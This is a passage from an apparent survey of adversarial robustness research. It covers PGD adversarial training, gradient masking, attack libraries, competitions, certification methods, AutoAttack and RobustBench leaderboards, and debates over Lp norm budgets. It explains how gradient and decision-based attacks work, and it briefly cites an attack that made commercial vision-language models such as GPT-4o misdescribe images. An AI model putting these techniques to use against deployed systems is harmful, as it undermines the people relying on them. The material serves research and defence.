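The inner problem might still have been intractable, since the loss of a deep network can have many local maxima in the ball. To examine this, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, and ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the L-infinity ball around each image until the loss levelled off. They did this for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

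The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers, and they were much lower for the adversarially trained networks. But the maxima were about as far apart as one would expect two random points in the ball to be, and the angle between them was close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

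From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, so a network resistant to PGD would resist all such attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where security proofs usually assume an attacker with limited computing power. The comparison adds a second restriction to the threat model, which is that the attacker must search the ball with gradients as well as stay inside it.

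They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist. The experiment is also limited because restarts test only whether the starting point matters. If something about the network makes its gradients uninformative, it affects every run in the same way, and the losses can agree closely while all being too low.

The many separate maxima also make near-ties likely, and the corollary to Danskin's theorem is least reliable when maxima are nearly tied. A training step of ordinary size can then lower one maximum and raise another. Drawing a new random start each time an image comes up probably helps, because training then uses different maxima over time.

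### Model size

Mądry and colleagues expected robust classification to need larger networks. In two dimensions, the L-infinity ball around a point is a square. A straight line may separate two groups of points and still cut through the squares around them, so a boundary that avoids all the squares has to be more complicated. On MNIST, they began with a convolutional network with 2 and 4 filters in its two convolutional layers, and repeatedly doubled its size until it was 16 times as large. The smallest networks could learn to classify ordinary digits, but when trained against PGD with ε = 0.3, they gave every image the same label.

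For CIFAR-10, the group compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times as wide. The table shows accuracy on test images at a budget of 8, with the standard network first and the wide one second.

| Training images | Unaltered | Fast gradient sign | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7%, 95.2% | 27.5%, 32.7% | 0.8%, 3.5% |
| Fast gradient sign | 87.4%, 90.3% | 90.9%, 95.1% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
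| PGD | 79.4%, 87.3% | 51.7%, 56.1% | 43.7%, 45.8% |

The networks trained with the fast gradient sign method were more accurate on images attacked with that method than on unaltered ones, but PGD fooled them every time. They had learned to recognise one narrow kind of perturbation. In the first version of the paper, Mądry and colleagues had instead concluded that training against even a weak attack helps. Its MNIST experiments on model size used a budget of 0.1, while the final version's used 0.3. At small budgets the loss is often close to linear, so one step finds nearly the same adversarial examples as many steps.

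With PGD training, the wider network was about eight percentage points more accurate than the simple one on unaltered test images, but only two points more accurate under PGD attack. Width had a far greater effect on the training images, where the average loss on adversarial versions fell from 1.11 for the simple network to 0.0218 for the wide one. By the ln 2 argument, the attack therefore fooled the wide network on at most about 3% of its training images. On test images, the seven-step attack used in training fooled it half the time. Training had solved the min-max problem well for the training images, but much of the resulting robustness did not carry over to new ones.

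### Robust accuracy

The main MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. Each training attack took 40 steps of size 0.01. The main CIFAR-10 results come from the wide network, trained against attacks that took seven steps of 2 brightness levels each. The next table gives the accuracy of both networks under attacks within their training budgets, 0.3 for MNIST and 8 brightness levels for CIFAR-10.

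| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's logit objective | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| Strongest PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest attack made on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The strongest PGD attack on MNIST used 100 steps and 20 random starts for each image, and the one on CIFAR-10 used 20 steps. The fast gradient sign method alone reduced the accuracy of an MNIST network trained without adversarial training from 99.2% to 6.4%.

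Mądry and colleagues considered the MNIST network very robust and the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", though a white-box attacker who knew everything about the network and took many steps failed on nearly half of the CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST, more steps and restarts lowered accuracy by almost four points within the same ball, so a result can depend considerably on the attacker's effort. Every figure in the table is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

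The MNIST network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of these had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter computes max(0, ax − b) for each pixel x, which is zero for every pixel darker than b/a. If that threshold is above 0.3, no permitted change to a black pixel affects the filter's output. The network had in effect learned the rounding trick from Goodfellow's MNIST footnote, which Xu, Evans and Qi had built into feature squeezing by hand. When Mądry and colleagues tried to build such features into a network without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack made it misclassify every test image.

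How well thresholding works depends on the budget and the norm. On MNIST, accuracy fell sharply once ε rose slightly above 0.3, while on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, it declined gradually. A threshold also does not correct a pixel that changes from black to white.

### The L2 tests

For the final version, Mądry and colleagues attacked the same networks under an L2 bound. PGD took 100 steps of 2.5ε/100 each, for a total distance of 2.5ε, so that it could cross the ball from any starting point.

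An L-infinity guarantee implies little about L2. The largest L2 ball that fits inside an L-infinity ball of radius 0.3 also has a radius of 0.3. A perturbation with an L2 length of 4.5 can turn 20 black pixels white, which is far outside that L-infinity ball. Yet PGD could not find adversarial examples for the MNIST network even at an L2 budget of 4.5. Perturbations of this size can change what the digit is, so a classifier that kept the same label under all of them would be wrong about some. In Goodfellow's comparison, a real 4 and a real 9 were only 2.83 apart in L2 distance.

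Mądry and colleagues did not believe the result, and cited later work by other groups showing that PGD overestimated this network's L2 robustness. They then ran 2,000 steps of a decision-based attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels and not its gradients. Under this attack, the network was much less robust than it had been under PGD, though still more robust than an ordinary one. They attributed the difference to the threshold filters, which hide the gradient. A pixel below the threshold has a gradient of zero, so PGD cannot detect that raising it to white would affect the output.

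The finding shows that a network can defeat gradient attacks without being robust, as defensively distilled networks had done. It does not refute the conjecture that PGD is the strongest attack that uses gradients, since the successful attack did not use them, but it makes PGD's failure weaker evidence of robustness. Within the L-infinity ball, the thresholds block most of the attacker's options, so PGD's failure there is more likely to reflect real robustness.

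### The public challenges

Mądry and colleagues published their code and their trained networks, and invited other researchers to attack the networks through separate challenges for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They hoped to measure the networks' robustness more accurately and perhaps find new attacks. For MNIST, they trained two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They released one and kept the other secret, so entrants could also try to fool a network whose parameters they did not have.

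The challenges were a good response to the main weakness of the evidence, which is that attacks may fail only because nobody has tried hard enough. However, they did not test the choice of ball. The MNIST challenge limited entrants to changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, which ruled out Sharma and Chen's L1-based examples.

### One set for training, attack and guarantee

Earlier work usually involved a norm at only one or two stages. Szegedy and colleagues used L2 to search for perturbations and to measure them. Defensive distillation didn't use a norm, so Carlini and Wagner could reasonably test it under three norms and compare the distances.

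Mądry and colleagues used the same L-infinity ball to define which altered images the network trained on, where the attack could search, and which perturbations the guarantee covered. Someone who preferred L2 could replace S in the formula, but would also have to change the attack's step and projection, train a new network and make a different claim. Testing the existing network under L2 could show that its robustness was narrow without disproving the original claim. The simplest way to compare a new defence with theirs was to keep the ball and its two budgets, 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10.

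## Competitions, certificates and benchmarks

A new defence could be hard to compare with Mądry and colleagues' even if it used the same norm ball and perturbation budgets, because any network looks robust against a weak attack. Researchers responded by sharing attack code, and later by running competitions and leaderboards with common rules, nearly all of which specified a norm.

### Attack libraries

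CleverHans is a free library of attacks that researchers can run against their own models. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) explained in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that a good score against home-made attack code may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is faulty. They asked researchers to use the library's attacks and report the version number and settings.

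The library had eleven attacks. For ten of them, choosing the attack largely settled the norm.

| Measure of size | Attacks |
|---|---|
| L-infinity | Fast gradient sign, iterated sign, PGD, sign steps with momentum, feature adversaries |
| L2 | L-BFGS, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack |
| L1 and L2 together | Elastic-net |
| L0 | Saliency map |

Feature adversaries make a network's internal response to one image resemble its response to another. The eleventh attack estimates gradients from the model's outputs and also takes a budget ε. The library included only one of Carlini and Wagner's three attacks, the L2 attack.

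Papernot and colleagues gave an example of how to report results, citing an accuracy of 97.9% "on a test set modified by fgsm with eps of 0.3". The example doesn't specify a norm, so readers have to know that ε in the fast gradient sign method is an L-infinity budget. They couldn't work this out from the formula in the report, which leaves out the sign function.

They also claimed too much when they wrote that a high accuracy measured with CleverHans would assure researchers that a model was robust. Shared code ensures that two models face the same attack, but that attack may be weak. For example, the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with the fast gradient sign method had resisted that method but not PGD.

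*Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) is a library built around minimum distortion instead. The user chooses a model, a definition of success, a distance measure and an attack, and the attack searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Foolbox turns even the fast gradient sign method into a minimum-distortion attack by trying different step sizes to find the smallest one that changes the label. Because any attack may miss the true minimum, Rauber and colleagues recommended running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation found for each image.

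Foolbox let users measure perturbations by mean squared distance, mean absolute distance, L-infinity or L0, or add their own measure. It also included attacks that blur the image or reduce its contrast, and it searched for the least blur that caused a mistake. But most of its stronger attacks suited one norm. DeepFool came in L2 and L-infinity versions, and the best attack that used only the predicted labels had separate versions for L2 and L0. Measuring an L2 attack by its L-infinity size would overstate a model's robustness, much as the L2 comparison in the DeepFool paper had put the fast gradient sign method at a disadvantage.

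Later versions of Foolbox also accept fixed budgets. A tutorial for the benchmark RobustBench, copied on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, runs Foolbox's LinfPGD attack with a budget of 8/255. The norm is now part of the attack's name, and the user sets only the size of the budget.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain organised a contest for the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) argued that researchers who test their own defence may miss the attack that breaks it, whereas rival teams have a reason to find it. Entrants could submit an untargeted attack, a targeted attack or a defence. The attacks were black-box and could not even query the defences they would face.

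The organisers collected new photographs that fitted the ImageNet classes, released 1,000 for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final. They ran every submission themselves:

1. Split the photographs into batches of 100 and give each batch a random L-infinity budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness levels out of 255.
2. Run each attack on each batch, telling it the budget and allowing 500 seconds.
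3. Project every altered image into the L-infinity ball around the original.
4. Run every defence on every altered image and count the correct labels.

The projection enforced the L-infinity bound on every entry. Submitting a saliency-map attack would have gained an entrant little, because the projection would have cut each change from black to white to at most 16 levels.

The final had 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted attacks. The organisers ranked each submission by its average score. Afterwards they also computed worst-case scores. A defence's worst-case score was its accuracy against the most damaging attack, and an attack's was the error rate it caused in the most resistant defence.

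| Submission | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ranked 1st | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Defence ranked 24th | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Best defence supplied by the organisers | 77.3% | 1.9% |
| Untargeted attack ranked 1st | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Untargeted attack ranked 2nd | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| Fast gradient sign | 34.6% | 1.7% |

The defence in 24th place would have won under the min-max standard of robust optimisation, because its 53.6% accuracy against its worst opponent was the highest of any defence. The winning defence misclassified 88% of the images from one attack. Even with the norm ball fixed, the ranking depended heavily on whether defences were scored on their average accuracy across attacks or their accuracy against the worst one.

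A team from Tsinghua University won all three tracks, and its methods suited the rule closely. Its untargeted attack added momentum to the iterated sign method, by keeping a running total g of past gradients:

gₖ₊₁ = μgₖ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁ and xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (ε/T) sign(gₖ₊₁).

Here μ sets how much past gradients count, and T is the number of steps. Each step moves a pixel by at most ε/T, so T steps cannot leave the L-infinity ball. Momentum smooths out changes of direction that help only against the networks used to make the attack, so the images transfer better to unknown networks. The team took ten steps against eight networks at once. Its defence was a network that removes perturbations before classification. The team trained it on 20,000 photographs altered by the one-step and iterated sign methods, both L-infinity attacks.

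Kurakin and colleagues warned that adversarial training tends to overfit to the region used to generate the adversarial examples. A model that resists changes within an L-infinity ball may fail on large changes to the background, even if a person could easily classify the new image. Their competition could not detect this failure because it scored only images inside such a ball.

A second competition the next year kept the three tracks and the norm. According to *CAAD 2018* (2018), the organisers set the limit at a whole number of brightness levels from 4 to 16, so that the distortions would be imperceptible.

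### Boxes and verifiers

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A certificate rules this out for one image and one norm ball by proving that no perturbation in the ball changes the output. The proof has to cover infinitely many images, and the L-infinity ball is the easiest to calculate with because it is a box, with separate lower and upper limits for each pixel.

Take a neuron that computes max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.1), an image (0.6, 0.3) and an L-infinity budget of 0.1. The first pixel then lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the second between 0.2 and 0.4. The sum inside the neuron is smallest when the first pixel is at its minimum and the second at its maximum, and largest in the opposite case:

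2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.1 and 2 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9.

After the ReLU, the output lies between 0 and 0.9. In general, the sum can move by up to ε‖w‖₁ in either direction, by the dual-norm rule. Every neuron in the layer gets an interval like this, and together the intervals form the input box for the next layer. The label is certified if, at the end, the lowest possible score of the true class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

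An L2 ball of radius 0.1 is no harder to handle at the first layer than an L-infinity box, since the sum can move by up to 0.1 × √13, or about 0.36. But the possible outputs of the whole layer no longer form a ball. Interval methods can still handle L2 by enclosing these outputs in a box and continuing as before. An L-infinity budget needs no such conversion because it is already a box.

Intervals are quick to compute but often too wide. A second neuron, max(0, −2x₁ + 3x₂ + 0.1), outputs between 0 and 0.3 for the same images. Adding the two neurons' intervals puts the sum of their outputs between 0 and 1.2. The true range is 0.2 to 0.9, because the pixel values that maximize the first output make the second output 0. Interval arithmetic ignores this connection, and the errors grow from layer to layer. A network may therefore be robust even when its intervals fail to prove it.

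*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani et al., 2016) defined a network's robustness at an image as the L-infinity size of the smallest perturbation that changes its label. It proposed two statistics: how often this size falls below a chosen ε, and its average when it does. A ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off, and an L-infinity ball is defined by linear constraints, so a linear-programming solver can search the part of the ball where no unit switches. An L2 ball would require a quadratic constraint.

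This search covers only one linear region, so it can miss smaller perturbations elsewhere, and its result is an estimate without a guarantee. It was still useful for checking other claims. Networks that Bastani's group had retrained on adversarial examples could overfit to the algorithm that generated those examples, and so looked more robust when tested with that algorithm than with another.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) covered all of a network's linear regions. Their solver treats each ReLU as either on or off, and splits the problem into two cases when it cannot avoid the choice. The method is exact, but the number of cases can double with every unit, and they proved that the general problem is NP-complete. They verified networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, including some tests of whether the advice stayed the same within an L-infinity box. Those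 networks had 300 ReLUs each, while image classifiers of the time had many thousands of units.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, gave up exactness for speed. If the sum z inside a neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0, they allow any output h that satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For the first neuron above, with l = −0.1 and u = 0.9, the last condition is h ≤ 0.9z + 0.09. When z is 0.4, the output must lie between 0.4 and 0.45, while the interval alone allows 0 to 0.9. All of these conditions are linear. Wong and Kolter obtained a bound on the worst-case loss that takes little more computation than a pass through the network, and trained on that bound. Their MNIST classifier had a proven error below 5.8% for every L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.1. The budget ε enters their bound through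 a single term, ε times an L1 norm, so switching to another attack norm would have required only replacing the L1 norm with the new norm's dual. They started with L-infinity, which gave later verifiers a published result in that norm to improve on.

### Why Gaussian noise certifies L2

Not all certificates favoured L-infinity. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used a method that needs no information about a network's layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies many noisy copies of the image and outputs the most common label.

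Suppose the top label has a probability of at least p_A under this noise and every other label has at most p_B. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the output. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

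The L2 norm enters because Gaussian noise is rotationally symmetric. Its density depends only on the Euclidean length of the noise, so moving the image a distance d has the same effect on the noise in every direction. For a given p_A, the most fragile classifier possible has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's direction. After a move of length d, the probability of the top label against such a boundary is

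Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers the top label's worst-case probability from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 0.75. A move of 0.64 lowers it to one half, where another label can tie with it. Any real classifier does at least as well. The formula depends only on the move's L2 length, d, and not on its direction.

An L-infinity ball fits inside an L2 ball of radius R if its radius is at most R/√n, where n is the number of values in the image. On CIFAR-10, where n is 3,072, an L2 radius of 0.64 therefore certifies L-infinity changes of up to about 2.9 brightness levels. On a photograph with 150,528 values, the same radius certifies only about 0.4 of a level, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit file can store. Other noise distributions can suit other norms, as Laplace noise suits L1, but Gaussian smoothing gives strong guarantees only in L2.

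Randomized smoothing certified L2 robustness for networks too large for the verifiers. Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of ImageNet test photographs at an L2 radius of 0.5. The method estimates probabilities by sampling, so each certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong, and each prediction takes many passes through the network. The mathematics of Gaussian noise thus kept research on L2 bounds active after 2017, for reasons unrelated to human perception or attackers' capabilities.

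### AutoAttack

Evaluating networks without certificates still required a reliable attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, and the fourth tries random square patches and uses no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network still classifies it correctly after all four attacks.

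One of the PGD versions uses cross-entropy, and the other divides the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. With logits of 8, 5 and 2 and the first class correct, this gives 3/6 = 0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the ratio, so a network can't weaken the attack by having large logits, as distilled networks had done to earlier attacks.

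The tutorial copied by Ecosyste.ms runs these two attacks on a small sample of 50 CIFAR-10 images, against a network that classifies 46 of them correctly. Ordinary PGD leaves 29 correct, a robust accuracy of 58%. The cross-entropy version fools the network on 19 of the 46, and the ratio version then fools it on one of the remaining 27. Together they leave 26 correct, a robust accuracy of 52%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack became popular partly because the user of a standard run has to supply only the model, the images, the name of a norm and a value of ε.

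### The leaderboards

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues then used AutoAttack to rank defences publicly on RobustBench, which they started in 2020. They opened leaderboards for L-infinity, L2 and common corruptions such as fog and blur because these were "the most studied settings in the literature", a reason unrelated to attackers. Users of the software select a "threat model" by name, and the options include Linf, L2 and corruptions.

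The table leaves out undefended networks. The first two rows describe the RobustBench leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in April 2026, and the last row describes its corruption leaderboard in August 2025. The ImageNet and L2 rows cover models that anyone can download, and their full leaderboards are slightly longer.

| Images and perturbation | Entries | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
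| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 29 | 59.68% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-10, common corruptions | 22 | 92.78% |

Mądry and colleagues chose the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 in 2017. Seven entries on the RobustBench leaderboard carry a note that their researchers used 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead. The difference of about a tenth of a brightness level matters only because everyone else uses 8/255.

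A fixed target made progress measurable. Mądry and colleagues' network ranks 79th with a robust accuracy of 44.04%, close to the 45.8% they had reported under their strongest PGD attack. The leading network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), is almost 30 points better and also classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 87.14% for Mądry and colleagues' network. It is far larger, and its training included 300 million synthetic images. At the bottom of the ranking, four published defences have a robust accuracy below 2%.

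*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* provides certificates for its entry, proving that the network withstands every permitted attack on 32.24% of images. Under AutoAttack, the network is correct on 32.64%, just 0.40 percentage points above the proven figure. The trade-off is an accuracy of only 44.73% on unaltered images.

AutoAttack can still miss adversarial examples. A network from *MeanSparse* (2024) scored 75.28% against it, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to the defence lowered this to 73.10%. Another entry processes images with a differential equation. Adversarial examples taken from the network it was built on helped lower its score from 71.28% to 64.20%. To limit such errors, the organisers of RobustBench accept only defences that have useful gradients, give the same answer every time and do not run an optimisation for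 each image. They also welcome stronger attacks from outsiders, as long as the perturbations stay in the same ball.

### Counting the norms

Entries on the RobustBench leaderboards partly measure how much researchers use each norm. Its downloadable collection has 75 defended CIFAR-10 entries for L-infinity and 20 for L2. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, L-infinity has 142 entries, or 88% of the total for the two norms. RobustBench has no leaderboard for L0 or L1.

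Sixteen of the 20 L2 entries come from projects that also have an L-infinity entry on CIFAR-10, so the L2 entries are less independent than one might assume from their number. Most of the researchers with L2 entries seem to have used L2 as a second test.

Several features of the collection distort the count. It has no L2 list for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, so the fairest comparison is on CIFAR-10, where L-infinity has 79%. A single paper can also supply several entries, and *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) has five in the L-infinity list. Most importantly, a defence must give the same answer every time, which excludes randomised smoothing, where much of the work on L2 took place, although the organisers acknowledge that smoothing offers real guarantees.

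The higher scores under L2 do not mean that robustness is easier in that norm, because the two leaderboards also differ in how much change they allow. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each by 2.3 brightness levels, while the L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows 8. Under Fawzi and colleagues' equal-volume rule, that L-infinity budget corresponds to an L2 radius of about 0.84.

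### Perturbations outside one ball

The corruption leaderboard has no norm bound by design. It tests models on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images altered by effects such as fog, blur and noise at five levels of severity. Fog can change nearly every pixel by far more than 8 intensity levels without hiding the object. Nobody optimises these images against a particular network, so the leaderboard measures robustness to ordinary image corruption and does not replace an adversarial test.

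RobustBench lists three pairs of networks that allow a comparison of the norms as training aids. The networks in each pair share the same design but differ in the norm ball used for adversarial training. The table shows their accuracy on corrupted images, on which an ordinary network scores 73.46%.

| Source of the networks | Trained for L2, 0.5 | Trained for L-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* | 88.23% | 82.82% |
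| *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020), extra data | 87.68% | 81.84% |
| *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training*, no extra data | 84.90% | 76.37% |

Training in either ball improved accuracy on corrupted images, but the L2 networks scored 5.4 to 8.5 points higher than their counterparts. Part of that gap reflects their higher accuracy on unaltered images, where they lead by 3.5 to 5.6 points. The smaller L2 budget may also explain some of it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ball's shape.

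The averages also hide failures. According to the RobustBench documentation, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 images with the heaviest fog, while three networks trained for L-infinity robustness correctly classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. The L-infinity leaderboard is therefore a poor guide for choosing a classifier for a foggy road.

The corruption leaderboard has 22 entries, compared with 98 for L-infinity on CIFAR-10, and six of the 22 are the norm-trained networks in the table. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) went further in *Testing Robustness against Unforeseen Adversaries*, letting an attacker optimise the fog, the snow or a warping of the image against each network. RobustBench has no leaderboard for these attacks.

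Other researchers kept the norms but trained against several at once, which makes S in the min-max objective the union of several balls. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, changed PGD so that each step compares the best moves for L-infinity, L2 and L1 and takes the one that raises the loss most. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with budgets of 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. It classified 47.0% of test images correctly when the attacker could use any of the three norms, compared with 40.6% for the best earlier method.

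Using the union of three norm balls as the threat model answers the complaint that a defence may fail as soon as the attacker changes norms, but it requires more computation and two more budgets to justify. It also doesn't cover perturbations outside all three balls. Two results for the union are comparable only if all three budgets match, while a result at 8/255 can already be compared with 98 others.

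### Standards and recent tests

Official documents rely on the norms less than the leaderboards do. The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It mentions L2 when describing randomised smoothing, which gives a guarantee in that norm. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers using formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust. Such a proof must specify exactly which inputs it covers, and a norm ball is the simplest specification to write down.

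Researchers have also applied the L-infinity budget to models that answer questions about images. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) retrained the image encoder used by several such models to withstand L-infinity changes of 2/255 or 4/255. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) altered pictures so that commercial models, including GPT-4o, described something else. It limited the change to 16/255 per pixel, the largest of the four budgets in the NIPS 2017 competition.

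## What researchers said the norms stood for

Researchers have bounded perturbations with the same few norms since 2013, but they have given at least four different reasons for caring about small changes: the change is too slight for a sensor to record, a person would not notice it, it leaves the true label as it was, and the bound makes the problem precise enough to measure progress. These reasons do not all support the same norm or budget.

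### Four claims and one picture

The table shows the size of three changes to a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels whose left half is dark (0.2) and right half is light (0.8). Moving the picture one pixel to the right turns one column of 32 light pixels dark.

| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel becomes brighter by 0.1 | 1,024 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| The picture moves one pixel to the right | 32 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
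| One dark pixel turns white | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The claim about sensors supports an L-infinity budget of about one brightness level, or 0.004. Any camera would record the brightening by 0.1, so sensor precision doesn't explain why a classifier should ignore it. It also doesn't justify the usual benchmark budgets, which range from four levels to more than 76.

If the bound stands for what people notice, the budget should come from tests with viewers. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the results would depend on how long people look and whether they have a reason to search for differences. In the example, most people would probably find the one-pixel move hardest to see and the white dot easiest. L2 ranks the three changes in the opposite order. L-infinity does better because the dot is the largest change under it, but the move still measures six times as large as the brightening. Gilmer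 and colleagues also note that a one-pixel move is subtle to people but, for most images, large in any Lp norm. Raising ε enough to allow it would also allow changes that anyone can see.

The claim about labels appeared briefly in 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to learning from "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". By 2018 it was Goodfellow's main reason for using norm balls. Paying people to label every attacked image is slow and expensive, but copying the original image's label is free. By this reasoning, the best norm is the one that covers the most images without changing their class, and the best budget is the largest one for which the class stays the same.

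An L-infinity budget of 0.3 is too large for the two-tone picture, because it lets an attacker turn both halves the same grey. Any smaller budget excludes the one-pixel move and the white dot, although neither changes what the picture shows. The whole ball has to be small enough to exclude the most damaging combination of changes. A picture with halves at 0 and 1 would stay recognisable at any budget below 0.5, so a single budget for all pictures has to suit those with the least contrast.

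Keeping changes invisible can therefore require a smaller budget than preserving labels does. A researcher who wants invisible changes would lower the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 if viewers could see them, but one who wants to test a classifier on as many labelled images as possible would raise it until the classes began to change.

To measure progress, researchers need only use the same norm and budget and be able to compute the result. By that standard alone, changing a single pixel would be an excellent choice, because a computer can try every possible change. A 32-by-32 picture with 256 brightness levels has only 1,024 × 255 = 261,120 of them. An L-infinity budget of 8/255, by contrast, allows 17 values for each pixel, or about 10¹²⁶⁰ images. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that robustness in a norm ball is often computable in theory but usually intractable in practice.

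Researchers preferred the harder problem, and Goodfellow valued the norm-ball game for its "clarity and difficulty". The game's rules were precise, but its difficulty led to inaccurate measurements of robustness. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers had shown that a total of 18 published defences were less robust than first reported.

### From a finding to a definition

In December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" could make a network misclassify an image. They had not set a maximum distance for the optimiser, so the perturbation's small size was a finding. The result would not have been surprising if the optimiser had needed to redraw the object.

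By August 2016, researchers were using the size of a perturbation to measure robustness. Carlini and Wagner wrote that the key question was "exactly how much distortion we must add" to change the classification. They described robustness as a measure of how easily one can find adversarial examples close to the original. A defence was better if the adversarial examples were farther from the original, but no particular distance separated success from failure.

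In June 2017, Mądry and colleagues instead set the limit first. They said the first step towards a guarantee was "a precise definition of the attacks our models should be resistant to", and they used an L-infinity ball to define which changes an attacker could make.

By February 2019, the distance limit had become part of the definition of an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues gave a formal rule under which a misclassified input is "a valid adversarial example" if its distance from the original is at most ε. They also gave a broader definition, with no distance limit, that covers any input designed to force an error. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still defines adversarial perturbations as "imperceptible changes to the input that flip a model's prediction", then bounds them formally with an Lp ball, which does not measure perceptibility.

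The older meanings survived alongside the newer ones, and some researchers had used limits earlier. Biggio's group set a maximum distance in 2013, and the fast gradient sign method used a fixed budget in 2014. But the last change affects what counts as a failure. If a white dot makes a network misclassify a picture, the altered picture is still not an adversarial example under an L-infinity definition with a budget of 8/255.

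In a 2018 lecture, Goodfellow, who coined the term while co-writing the 2013 paper, rejected the narrow definition in favor of one that covers any input an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The input doesn't have to be an altered version of an existing image. One of the lecture's examples is an ordinary phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". The attack doesn't have to succeed either, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%.

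### Two lines of research

Biggio and Roli argue that some of this confusion arose because research on deep networks developed largely separately from an older field that already studied attacks on learned classifiers. That field held a workshop at NIPS in 2007, and an annual workshop on AI and security reached its tenth edition in 2017. Even before the spam research of 2004, Matsumoto and colleagues had shown that fake fingerprints made from plastic-like materials could fool identity checks.

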